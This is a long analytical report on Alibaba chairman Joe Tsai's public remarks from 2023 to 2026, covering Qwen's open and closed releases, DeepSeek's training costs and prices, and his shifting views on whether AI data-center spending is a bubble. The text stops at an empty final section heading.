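# Joe Tsai on AI investment, open-source models and US–China competition

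## Joe Tsai's role at Alibaba and the record of his remarks on AI

Joe Tsai is a co-founder and the chairman of Alibaba Group, the Chinese company behind the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, the cloud computing business Alibaba Cloud and the Qwen family of AI models. Since he became chairman in September 2023, he has spoken about AI at investor meetings, trade fairs, universities and government summits, mostly outside mainland China. He repeatedly discusses a few questions in which Alibaba has a financial stake: what AI models should cost, whether their makers should give them away, how much to invest in data centers, and whether it makes sense to speak of a race between the United States and China.

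Tsai's background is in law and finance. After two degrees from Yale, he practised tax law in New York, served as general counsel of a buyout firm called Rosecliff, and from 1995 worked in Asia as a private equity investor for Investor AB of Sweden's Wallenberg family, according to his official biography, Alibaba's *Joe Tsai*. He joined Alibaba in 1999, and was its finance chief until 2013 and then its executive vice chairman until 2023. He has never been chief executive. He was chief operating officer for three months, until Jack Ma, the co-founder who led the company, told him he had "no clue how to do operations", as Tsai recalled in an interview that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in March. Eddie Wu, the present chief executive, took up his post on 10 September 2023, the day Tsai became chairman. Wu is also a co-founder, but he is an engineer who had been chief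 technology officer of Taobao and of the payment service Alipay, according to Alibaba's (2023) announcement of the succession.

### The 2023 refocusing

At Stanford, the interviewer asked Tsai which quick decisions he had made on his return as chairman. "I wouldn't say I made the decision," he replied, explaining that the new management team, including Wu, had decided together. They picked e-commerce and AI combined with cloud computing (renting out computing power and software over the internet) as the two businesses in which Alibaba had to be very good. Alibaba already had a large cloud business, but it ran on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. The team expected AI to shift demand to GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once.

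After choosing those two areas, they moved the best people and most of the capital into them and looked for ways out of much of the rest. Tsai's reason was that managers have limited attention and cannot watch eight businesses in a day. He called the company's old habit of presenting six divisions to investors "stupid". Managers of other units pleaded with him that their units were strategic, and he told some of them that their units were not.

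When Alibaba refocused, it kept the food delivery service Ele.me, even though Ele.me had about 20% of its market against a rival's 70% and investors kept asking when Alibaba would exit the business. Tsai answered that couriers who can deliver a meal in 30 minutes can also deliver a phone or a suitcase, so selling Ele.me would have meant selling a delivery network the shopping business was going to need. Alibaba has since renamed it Taobao Instant Commerce and moved it into its Chinese e-commerce group. The refocusing seems to have ranked Alibaba's businesses by priority more than it eliminated them, as the company's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) still lists groceries, logistics, health, maps and entertainment under "other businesses".

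The documents from 2023 also show a more complicated sequence of events than the story told at Stanford. When Tsai and Wu took over, Alibaba was planning to spin off the cloud unit, one of its two future core businesses. Daniel Zhang, the outgoing chairman and chief executive, had been due to lead the unit, but on the day of the handover Alibaba (2023) told the Hong Kong stock exchange that Wu would run it instead and that the spin-off would go ahead under separate management. Two days later Wu told staff in a letter that the company's priorities were users and AI, as the South China Morning Post reported in *New Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu sharpens focus*. Alibaba did not cancel the spin-off until November. It said tighter US export restrictions on advanced chips had created too much uncertainty for the plan to raise shareholder value, according to Le (2024) in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers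 in AI development ‘by two years’*.

AI was a priority from the first week, but keeping the cloud business inside the group became one only later, partly because of the US government. Tsai concedes some of this. He told the Stanford audience that Alibaba's AI businesses had emerged at different times with "no grand design", that the result could look haphazard in hindsight, and that some luck was involved.

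In Alibaba's *Letter from our Chairman and our CEO* (2024), Tsai and Wu named e-commerce and cloud computing as the company's two core businesses and said AI would speed up both. By October 2026, Tsai was describing the core businesses differently. *Joe Tsai* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Turin he named them as e-commerce and "full-stack" AI, with computing infrastructure as one part of the AI business. He also divided Alibaba's history into "BC" and "AD" periods, split at 2023, according to *阿里巴巴蔡崇信最新发声：AI将变成隐性基础设施* (陈, 2026).

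### What the layers do

In June 2026, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, Tsai listed four layers of AI at which Alibaba works as a full-stack company: chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. According to the transcript, *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026), he left out energy because the Chinese state has already built an efficient grid.

A cloud company can charge for both training and inference. Training builds a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. In *Rethinking AI development*, a February 2025 article, Tsai compared training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) to raising a child to postgraduate level, with 25 years of books and teachers. By the same analogy, inference is the graduate's working life.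 Training is a large cost that comes before any use, while inference adds a small cost with every request.

T-Head, a subsidiary that designs chips, is the bottom layer of Alibaba's stack. The annual report describes T-Head's GPU as in production at scale and suited to both training and inference. In November 2026 Wu told investors that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Three years earlier, Alibaba had blamed chip restrictions for a cancelled spin-off.

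By revenue in 2025, Alibaba was the world's fourth-largest provider of rented computing infrastructure and the largest public cloud provider in China, according to rankings from the research firms Gartner and IDC cited in its annual report. The cloud business began about 17 years ago as an in-house tool. Alibaba's shopping sites were producing so much data that, Tsai said in Paris, continuing to pay outside database and storage suppliers would have used up all of its profits. Its engineers wrote software that lets tens of thousands of machines work as one, and Alibaba later sold the service to others.

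Qwen is the model layer. Customers who do not want to run a model themselves can pay to send requests to one on Alibaba's machines, an offering the company calls model-as-a-service. The top layer is applications, including the Qwen app, a consumer assistant launched in November 2025 and connected to Alibaba's shopping, travel, map and payment services, and Wukong, which coordinates AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for businesses. Tsai argues for owning all four layers because nobody can yet tell where among them the profits will end up.

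Tsai usually calls capital spending "capex", meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centers. Tsai generally uses the term for the American ones, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose budgets are larger than Alibaba's. By his figure, e-commerce still brings in more than 80% of Alibaba's revenue, and it pays for much of the company's AI.

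### Qwen, open and closed

Alibaba released the first Qwen model in August 2023. Many Qwen models are open source, meaning anyone may download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and adapt it. "Open-weight" is more exact, because developers usually don't release the training data, but Tsai and most people in the industry say "open source". A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users can reach it only through an app or a paid interface.

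The Qwen brand covers both open and proprietary models, though Tsai speaks of it on stage as an open model. In the 2024 letter, he and Wu called Qwen a "proprietary" model and explained that the open versions brought extra demand for it and, in turn, for Alibaba's computing.

Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) put total downloads in February 2026 at over one billion, with more than 200,000 derivative models that others had built from Qwen. *蔡崇信最新发声：模型开源才能创造可持续、普惠的时代智能* (胡, 2026) reported that in November Tsai gave a figure of more than four billion downloads across over 470 open models. These are the company's own counts, and they don't show how many people use the models. One developer may download the same file many times, and an automated system even more often, while a firm that downloads a model once may serve thousands of people with it. The number of derivative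 models is probably a better sign of real use, since each one took some work to make, but neither measure is a good guide to revenue.

### What kind of witness he is

Tsai speaks for a company that sells computing and makes AI models. If AI becomes cheap and widely used, Alibaba Cloud has more to sell, and if open models win, Qwen is well placed. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, and the 2024 letter openly set out the commercial logic. But his claim that open models are good for the world is weak evidence that they are, because he would have reason to make it either way. Remarks that cut against Alibaba's interest deserve more weight. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind" the leading American ones, and that US chip restrictions had hurt Alibaba's cloud business. Even so, the second admission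 carried fairly little risk because, as he pointed out, the company had already disclosed it.

Tsai does not run Alibaba's research. The company's chief scientist is Jingren Zhou, whom DIGITIMES's *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence* (2026) lists among the senior figures at a company outing that Tsai missed. When Alibaba set up a new AI unit called Token Foundry in June 2026, Wu took direct control of it, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba CEO Takes Direct Control of New AI Business Unit* (2026). Tsai spoke of understanding AI "as a lay person" in a conversation with a J.P. Morgan banker, excerpted in Alibaba Cloud's *Joe Tsai on Why Alibaba Is All in on AI*. When his host at VivaTech in 2026 introduced him as the man behind open-source AI, Tsai said, "That's totally untrue," and credited colleagues.

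Tsai is presumably passing on what engineers tell him when he talks about what a model can do or how far one laboratory trails another. He knows far more at first hand about capital, cash flow and what large customers ask for, though he admits the limits of his knowledge there too. When a Stanford student asked about misunderstood decisions on capital, he said investors were trying to work out whether Alibaba was dividing its money correctly among the layers, and added, "I don't even have the right answer for you."

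Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, and Tsai chairs the newspaper's board. The paper regularly reports his speeches and published his February 2025 article, with his board role stated in the byline. Its reporting is a reasonable source for what he said, but its decision to publish his article is not evidence that an independent editor found his argument persuasive.

### His main appearances

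Tsai's early remarks as chairman were closer to a sales pitch than his later ones. In his first public speech in the role, at Alibaba Cloud's Apsara Conference, he said that 80% of China's technology companies and half of its large-model developers ran on Alibaba Cloud, which he wanted to be "the most open cloud in the era of AI" (Cao, 2023, *Alibaba’s cloud unit now serves 80% of Chinese tech companies*). The arguments that drew wider attention date from February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with its low-cost open models.

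| Date | Place | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | Hangzhou | Apsara Conference |
| 3 April 2024 (published) | Podcast | Interview with Nicolai Tangen, Norges Bank Investment Management |
| 13 February 2025 | Dubai | World Governments Summit |
| 12 March 2025 | Singapore | CNBC Converge Live |
| 25 March 2025 | Hong Kong | HSBC Global Investment Summit |
| May 2025 | Macau | BEYOND Expo, closing ceremony |
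| September 2025 | Los Angeles | All-In Summit |
| 5 November 2025 | Hong Kong | Lecture series, HKU Business School |
| 4 February 2026 | Dubai | World Governments Summit |
| 20 March 2026 (published) | Stanford | View From The Top interview |
| March 2026 | Beijing | China Development Forum |
| 18 June 2026 | Paris | VivaTech |
| 7 October 2026 | Turin | Wave by Vento |
| 3 November 2026 | Wuzhen | World Internet Conference |

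Tsai made the All-In remarks in September 2025, as TelecomLive's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says* (2025) noted. The organisers released the recording on 8 October, and press reports often date the remarks to that month.

The quality of the record varies by occasion. Stanford and VivaTech 2026 have long transcripts, both produced with the help of software and both containing errors. In the VivaTech transcript, from Paris, Tsai mentions "cloud code" as an example of AI for programmers, which is almost certainly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Alibaba (2025) summarized his Singapore remarks, and the company's news site, Alizila, summarized his 2025 Dubai remarks in *Joe Tsai on Alibaba’s AI Leadership* (2025). Both summaries paraphrase more than they quote. His two best-known statements on an AI bubble, a warning in a Hong Kong speech in March 2025 and a denial in Dubai in February 2026,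 are better documented because outside journalists quoted him. Meyer (2025) quoted the warning in *Alibaba’s chair issues ‘bubble’ warning about U.S. AI investments*, and Khan (2026) quoted the denial in *There is no AI bubble, Alibaba Group chairman says*.

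## Cheaper models after DeepSeek and the case for open source

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek said R1 matched o1, OpenAI's closed model of the same kind, and charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price. Tsai gave his interpretation within a month, in his South China Morning Post article and in a talk at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 13 February.

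### The argument of February 2025

Before DeepSeek, Tsai wrote, AI companies were competing to train the smartest frontier model, and only the few that could each invest $60 billion to $80 billion a year in computing could take part. He objected by comparing this to raising children. If only a few rich parents can afford to raise a Nobel Prize winner, he argued, a contest over who has the smartest children leaves out nearly everyone.

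DeepSeek's papers suggested to Tsai that good engineering could replace much of that spending. He was firmer in Dubai than in print, saying the company had "actually demonstrated" that engineering can cut the cost of both training and inference, as Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Has Taught Us Value of Open Source* (2025). Because DeepSeek had released its models, other companies could run a capable model in a data center or on a laptop and build a product on it without paying for the training.

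Tsai thought a small model would do for many products. In the full text, which Malaysia SME's *It is no longer about who has the most advanced AI model* reproduces, he gave the example of a shopping assistant, which does not need a trillion parameters. Investors put money where there is revenue, and revenue comes from applications, so he expected value to move from the largest general models to specialized, useful ones. He also expected money to move out of computing infrastructure, but it did not.

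In the article, Tsai predicted that building the most intelligent model "in a vacuum" would in time be worth almost nothing. In Dubai he said that if your only purpose is to develop a closed-source system, "the value of that endeavor is approaching zero". The article's claim is hard to dispute, because nobody pays for intelligence they can't use. The Dubai claim is much bolder, and his premises don't really support it, because a closed company can also read DeepSeek's papers and adopt the same methods while keeping its own model closed.

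### What DeepSeek spent

Much of the excitement about DeepSeek's costs came from one number, $5.6 million, which Tsai did not use in his article. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this figure for V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek released a few weeks before R1. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it has many specialist parts and runs only some of them at any moment. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces the computing needed to train the model and to produce each answer.

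DeepSeek-AI calculated the cost by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

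On a cluster of 2,048 chips, this comes to about 57 days of work. The total covers only the final training run. DeepSeek-AI noted that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and since the $2 is a notional rent, it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. Heise online's *DeepSeek*, drawing on an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the total was probably a small part of the real bill. The total is also not the cost of R1, the model that caused the panic. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains that DeepSeek made R1 by putting V3's base model through four more stages of fine-tuning.

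The $5.6 million figure also isn't comparable to the $60 billion to $80 billion in Tsai's article. Those budgets pay for data centers that serve customers for years, and training a model is only one use of them.

The premise holds in a more modest form, since cheaper training let one more very good laboratory compete with the leaders but did not open the field to everyone. With about 2,000 chips, DeepSeek trained a model that scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks compiled by SemiAnalysis, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the skill involved was scarce. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimization well.

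### Prices then and now

For most companies, the price of using a model matters more than the cost of training it. On a like-for-like basis, o1 cost about 27 times as much as R1 for both input and output. Zhang's report of the Dubai talk misleadingly implied a ratio of more than 100 for input, because it compared o1's price of $15 per million tokens with an R1 price of 1 yuan (14 cents) that applied only to cached input, meaning text that DeepSeek's servers had recently processed and could reuse. Other input cost 4 yuan, according to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, or 55 cents on DeepSeek's own dollar list.

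A low price does not prove a low cost, however, because a company can sell at a loss to win customers. V3's launch prices were promotional, and on 9 February, four days before Tsai spoke in Dubai, DeepSeek raised its output price from 2 yuan to 8, as TechNode (2025) reported.

The table compares prices from early 2025 and late 2026. The late 2026 prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). All prices are per million tokens, without caching.

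| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, early 2025 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| DeepSeek R1, early 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, 2026, peak hours | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026, peak hours | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | $1.50 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek's best model now costs more per token at peak hours than R1 did. DeepSeek halves the price outside those hours, making output slightly cheaper than R1's. So prices for the best Chinese models have not kept falling, although buyers get a far better model for the money. American prices remain much higher. An analysis by the business site FourWeekMBA, to which Stan links, puts Qwen4-Max's output price 91% below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That would make OpenAI's price about $50, or eleven times Qwen4-Max's.

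Prices per token are also becoming a worse guide to what customers pay, because models use different numbers of tokens to finish the same job. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, Qwen4-Max used 24% to 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor, and the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

### The cancelled New Year holiday

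In February Tsai had written about DeepSeek mainly as good news for everyone else. In June 2025, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he described Alibaba's reaction. TechNode (2025) reported that Alibaba's engineers, who had been working on the same things, read DeepSeek's papers and asked, "Holy cow, how come we have fallen behind?" The engineering leads cancelled the Chinese New Year holiday and told everyone to "sleep in the office", according to The Star's *Alibaba staff worked through holiday after DeepSeek breakthrough* (2025).

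Tsai said that "the Qwen series of models" came out of this within a few weeks, which can't be quite right because Qwen was already more than a year old. Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* matches the story to Qwen2.5-Max, which Alibaba launched on 28 January 2025, Chinese New Year's Eve and eight days after R1. Eight days is too short to train a large model from scratch, so the staff probably gave up their holiday to finish one already well advanced.

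Alibaba answered DeepSeek's open model with Qwen2.5-Max, whose weights it did not release. It did publish other models openly in January 2025, including Qwen2.5-VL, which handles images as well as text. Sixteen days after Qwen2.5-Max came out, Alibaba's chairman said in Dubai that purely closed development was nearly worthless. PyTorchKR noted that the first downloadable Max model was Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026.

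### Closed models since then

Companies that sell access to closed models are not in trouble, though they should be by now if the Dubai claim were right. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in the Taipei Times (2026), asked how the company could justify that figure when Chinese rivals were giving away something nearly as good. A valuation is a bet on future profits and could turn out to be wrong, but customers are also paying prices like the one for GPT-6 Astra when much cheaper models are easily available. A commentary in Fortune (2026) that sides with open models describes the closed companies' business as charging "a huge premium" for higher intelligence.

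Customers who pay for closed models get a lead of several months over open ones. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. The difference in scores is about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, so Tsai made his argument when the evidence favored it most.

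With a lag of this size, any single closed model loses value quickly, because within a year someone will be giving away an equivalent. The company that made it need not suffer if it keeps producing better models. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up": once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task collapses, but by then closed models can do something new that people will pay for.

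Tsai's claim about specialized uses has stronger support. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automated work, where a cheap model that is good enough beats an expensive one. Startups also build on open models, as he described. Cursor, a coding-tool maker, disclosed in March 2026 that it had based its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Thorbecke noted in the Taipei Times.

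### How a free model earns money

In Dubai in February 2026, Tsai divided developers of open models into those with nothing else to sell and full-stack companies, which can make money from another layer of the stack. According to Alibaba, he put the company in the second group because customers pay to train, develop and run models on its cloud.

As the Fortune commentary points out, running a large model takes GPUs, security, monitoring and maintenance, and most users would rather not bother, so they rent access instead. A company with data centers can earn money from hosting, while a company with only a model has to compete with every other host of that model, none of which paid to train it. Tsai was also doubtful about consumer subscriptions, saying it "remains to be seen" whether a developer can make money from them (World Governments Summit, 2026).

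As support, Alibaba cites 34% growth in cloud revenue in the September quarter of 2025 and AI-related revenue that had at least doubled year on year for nine quarters running. But Tsai said customers run "their models" on Alibaba's machines, and those models need not be Qwen. A customer that runs DeepSeek there also pays Alibaba for computing, while one that runs Qwen with an American hosting company pays Alibaba nothing. Free Qwen models may well bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, but growth in total cloud revenue can't show how many.

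### Counting Qwen's users

Download figures do not fill that gap. Alibaba's count reached three billion in August 2026, about three times the February figure. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, described the three billion as six months of downloads, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives it as a running total across all platforms, which fits the February figure better. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own pages in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

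Qwen is far ahead of Google and Meta in downloads, but repeated automated downloads favor small, old models that developers once built into something and then left alone. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers so that software can search them, is also far ahead of Google and Meta. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to baeke.info's (2026) summary of Hugging Face's report, or about three-quarters of the figure for the whole Qwen family. None of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022.

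Counts of models derived from Qwen differ. In August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, up from 90,000 in February 2025. Hugging Face found 151,448 on its site, 2.6 times as many as for Meta's models, with roughly 200 more added daily, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba may be including other sites or using a looser definition. Some derivatives are useful but hardly new products, since they are compressed copies made to run on cheaper hardware.

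### Why Chinese companies share, and what Alibaba keeps

Tsai has given two explanations of why Chinese companies release their models, one commercial and one philosophical. In Dubai in 2026, he said that software sold by subscription never matured in China, so charging users for access to a model "has never been a primary business model" there, as Business Today quoted him. A company in such a market gives up little revenue by giving its model away. In Turin in October 2026, according to 陈, he said that AI developers should share their advances much as a top university opens its doors to the world and offers financial aid, and that Chinese companies had chosen to do so on principle.

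A company that shares its models on principle should keep sharing them when they become valuable, but one that shares them because nobody would pay should start charging as soon as somebody will. Interconnect adds a third motive, which is that companies that are behind release their models to catch up and reduce the leader's advantage, as Meta did with Llama. Like the commercial motive, this suggests that a company will stop sharing once its position improves.

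Alibaba has mostly charged for its best models. Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, was closed, like Qwen2.5-Max before it. In April 2026 the company released its third proprietary model, and Thorbecke suggested in the Taipei Times that it was looking for ways to offset its costs and escape a price war. The one clear exception was Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba published in August. On 16 November, thirteen days after Tsai, speaking in Wuzhen, had cited Qwen's four billion downloads, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept it closed. It promised smaller open versions, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle.

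Safety may have played a part in the decision. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reported that Alibaba strengthened the model's safeguards after a series of incidents raised worries about cyberattacks using open models. Protecting a technical lead is a less convincing reason, because Qwen4-Max does not have much of one. It came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 48.5, while Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, according to Stan.

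Tsai's university comparison fits this arrangement, perhaps better than he intended. A university that offers financial aid still charges full fees to those who can afford them, and Alibaba gives away its smaller models while selling access to the largest. This is a reasonable business strategy and close to what he and Wu told shareholders in 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that closed models are losing their value. On 17 November, PyTorchKR found no Qwen4 weights on Hugging Face, and Alibaba had not announced the sizes or release dates of the open versions.

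## Whether AI spending is a bubble

Alibaba can afford to give models away because it sells the computing that runs them, but someone has to pay for the data centers years before the revenue arrives. People who call this spending a bubble may mean that some developers are building on spec, before any customer has signed a contract, or that the whole industry is spending more than demand will ever repay. Either problem can occur without the other, since a developer with no tenant can go bankrupt in a healthy market, and a fully rented data center can still be a bad investment if its tenants never earn enough to keep paying. Tsai's warning in 2025 was mostly about building on spec, while his denials of a bubble in 2026 were about total spending.

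### The warning in Hong Kong

On 25 March 2025, at HSBC's investment summit, Tsai said he was "astounded" by the sums being discussed in the United States. He cited Stargate, a data-center project on which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle said they would spend $500 billion. "I don't think that's entirely necessary," he said.

Tsai's warning of a bubble was specifically about some data centre projects that had begun raising money without "uptake" agreements, meaning commitments from customers. He saw in this "the beginning of some kind of bubble", according to The Edge Malaysia's *Alibaba’s Tsai warns of ‘bubble’ in AI data centre build-out* (2025), and said, "I start to get worried when people are building data centres on spec."

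Tsai was less definite about total spending. He said people were investing ahead of visible demand because they projected much more later. He left the audience to decide whether they were right, with Meyer quoting him as saying, "You can make a judgement." He immediately added that the worry did not reduce Alibaba's excitement about AI. His remark about the $500 billion criticized the scale of the American AI boom, but he did not say that the whole boom was a bubble.

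Alibaba's shares fell more than 3% in Hong Kong that day, but it isn't clear that investors were reacting to this remark. Analysts barely discussed it, and the one quoted in *Alibaba says to restart hiring, sees signs of start of AI bubble* (Wu and Li, 2025) talked about jobs and DeepSeek. Tsai's best support came before the speech, in February, when analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen saw signs that Microsoft was cancelling some leases on American data centers, as The Edge Malaysia noted. Microsoft's executives played this down and kept to their plan to spend $80 billion that fiscal year. Meyer suspected "a hint of a taunt" in the warning, because a day earlier Alibaba had released a model small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer.

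### Alibaba's own pledge

Tsai had made a related prediction in Dubai that February. Zhang reported him as saying that, after DeepSeek, people would begin to move money from computing infrastructure, where they had been putting "hundreds of billions of dollars", into applications. Tsai's own figures from a year later show that this was wrong. He said each large American company had raised its annual spending from $60–80 billion to $120–150 billion.

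Alibaba did not act on the prediction either. In the same month it pledged at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. A month later Tsai, its chairman, criticized American companies for building ahead of demand.

The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that Alibaba was not building on spec. It already had a large cloud business and, according to Alibaba, Tsai had said in Singapore two weeks earlier that the money would meet growing demand in China. The plan was also modest by American standards, since its three-year total was about half what Amazon had pledged for 2025 alone.

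That addresses the complaint about developers without customers, but Amazon and Microsoft could say the same, because they also build for cloud businesses with customers. Alibaba was also investing ahead of demand, as Tsai more or less conceded at Stanford a year later. Data centers, energy and equipment take so long to secure, he said, that "you just have to believe that there's going to be demand," according to the transcript from Stanford Graduate School of Business.

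### "There is no bubble"

On 4 February 2026, back in Dubai, Tsai again called the growth in capital spending "astounding", but this time he concluded that "there is no bubble", Khan reported. The organisers' account quotes him more fully: "there is no bubble if these models operate on the current path of trajectory" (World Governments Summit). Most headlines left out that condition, which has held so far, as models have kept improving.

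Tsai gave three reasons why companies would need more computing power. People still believed in the scaling law, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. Developers were also using more computing power at the inference stage, running models longer on each answer to improve accuracy. And models that generate images and video use a lot of GPU capacity.

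The point about inference helps to explain why his 2025 prediction failed. He had expected cheaper models to reduce the need for infrastructure, but R1, the cheap model that had impressed him, uses extra computing power for each answer. Not everyone needs vast capacity for inference, however. In November 2026 a Tencent executive said his company could run it on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). But Tencent had reason to sound unconcerned, because Washington had just tightened its chip controls.

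All three of Tsai's reasons concern how much computing AI companies will want, not whether customers will pay enough for the results. On that question Tsai, a former chief financial officer, said "I hate to be the chief financial officer of one of these companies," because finance chiefs have to explain the return on investment to shareholders and "they can't do that".

In the Stanford interview published that March, Tsai went further and said that "a lot of philosophical pursuit of AGI" was driving demand. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. He advised students to judge demand instead by what users and businesses need and "what the market can bear". This undercuts part of his case in Dubai that "there is no bubble", because some of the demand behind that claim comes from laboratories buying computing in pursuit of AGI. These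 laboratories are largely spending their investors' money, and can continue only while those investors believe in the goal.

### What he said in Paris

At VivaTech in June 2026, the interviewer asked Tsai whether there was a "kind of bubble" in AI infrastructure and whether the industry needed so much capacity when some models were more efficient than others. Tsai replied, "I don't think so," according to both the raw captions of *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* and a tidied transcript of the same talk. His reply is slightly ambiguous because the question had two parts, but he went on to say that it was natural to ask about overcapacity and that he was optimistic because the market was so large. This can fairly be read as a denial that there is a bubble, though he didn't repeat the sentence from Dubai.

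Tsai also said that China was "very underinvested" in AI infrastructure and that its companies should invest more. Asked why Alibaba did not spend as much as the Americans, he said its capital and free cash flow limited it. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after paying for its operations and capital spending.

Alibaba's written summary, *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI*, keeps the remark about China but leaves out the exchange about a bubble. It also changes the meaning of his best-known figure. The summary quotes him as saying that AI is "driving at least half" of the world's $100 trillion economy. On the recording, he said that half of the world's output "is about human productivity and human intelligence", and that this half was AI's market. *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026) quotes him correctly.

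Tsai has not strictly contradicted himself. Someone can worry about developers who have no customers and still think total demand will justify total spending. In Dubai and Paris, he did not retract what he had said about building on spec. But his view of the scale of American spending clearly changed. In 2025 he thought $500 billion was unnecessary, and in Paris he defended more than $800 billion in a single year.

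New evidence may have persuaded him, since demand for Alibaba's own computing had grown quickly. His interests had changed too. On a call in November 2025, the company's managers told investors that the 380 billion yuan plan might be "on the low side" and that the payoff was hard to quantify, according to a machine-written summary by MarketBeat (2025). If Tsai had called such spending a bubble three months later, he would have been arguing against the budget of the company he chairs.

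### From $10 trillion to $50 trillion

In Paris, Tsai responded to fears of overcapacity by citing AI's total addressable market, which he put at $50 trillion, half of world output. Total addressable market is the revenue available if every possible customer bought, so it is an upper bound, not a forecast.

In Singapore in March 2025 he had put it at $10 trillion. According to Alibaba, he reached that figure by assuming that AI could enhance 20% of the world's labor. At that rate, all of the world's labor is worth $50 trillion, so the later estimate uses the same base but counts all of it. He didn't explain in Paris why he had gone from 20% to 100%. Constantin reported that in Turin in October, Tsai tied the $50 trillion to the productivity of knowledge workers alone, which can't be right if the same sum covers all human work.

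Whether the spending looks affordable depends heavily on which figure is used. Suppose the industry spends $1 trillion every year on assets that last five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. Each year's trillion then has to bring in about $264 billion annually for five years. With five batches of assets in service at once, the industry needs about $1.3 trillion a year after operating costs such as electricity and salaries. That is 2.6% of $50 trillion but 13% of $10 trillion. If operating costs took half of revenue, the shares would double to about 5% and 26%. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Tsai.

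Even these percentages are too optimistic, because the $50 trillion is what people earn or produce by working, and a supplier of AI can collect only part of the value of any labor it saves. If software does $100 worth of a clerk's work, the employer will not pay $100 for it, because switching would then save nothing. Competition between AI suppliers pushes the price down further, and the application maker, the model developer, the cloud company and the chip designer have to share what remains. The more the cheap open models that Tsai himself advocates bring down prices, the smaller the share of that $50 trillion that will reach the companies building the data centers.

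Tsai's estimate shows that the possible benefits are large compared with the spending, but not that those spending the money will receive them. In Paris, he admitted that he was relying on belief. He said that whether artificial intelligence would add value to humankind was "like religion", and that he did not want to convert the audience.

### What the hyperscalers have committed

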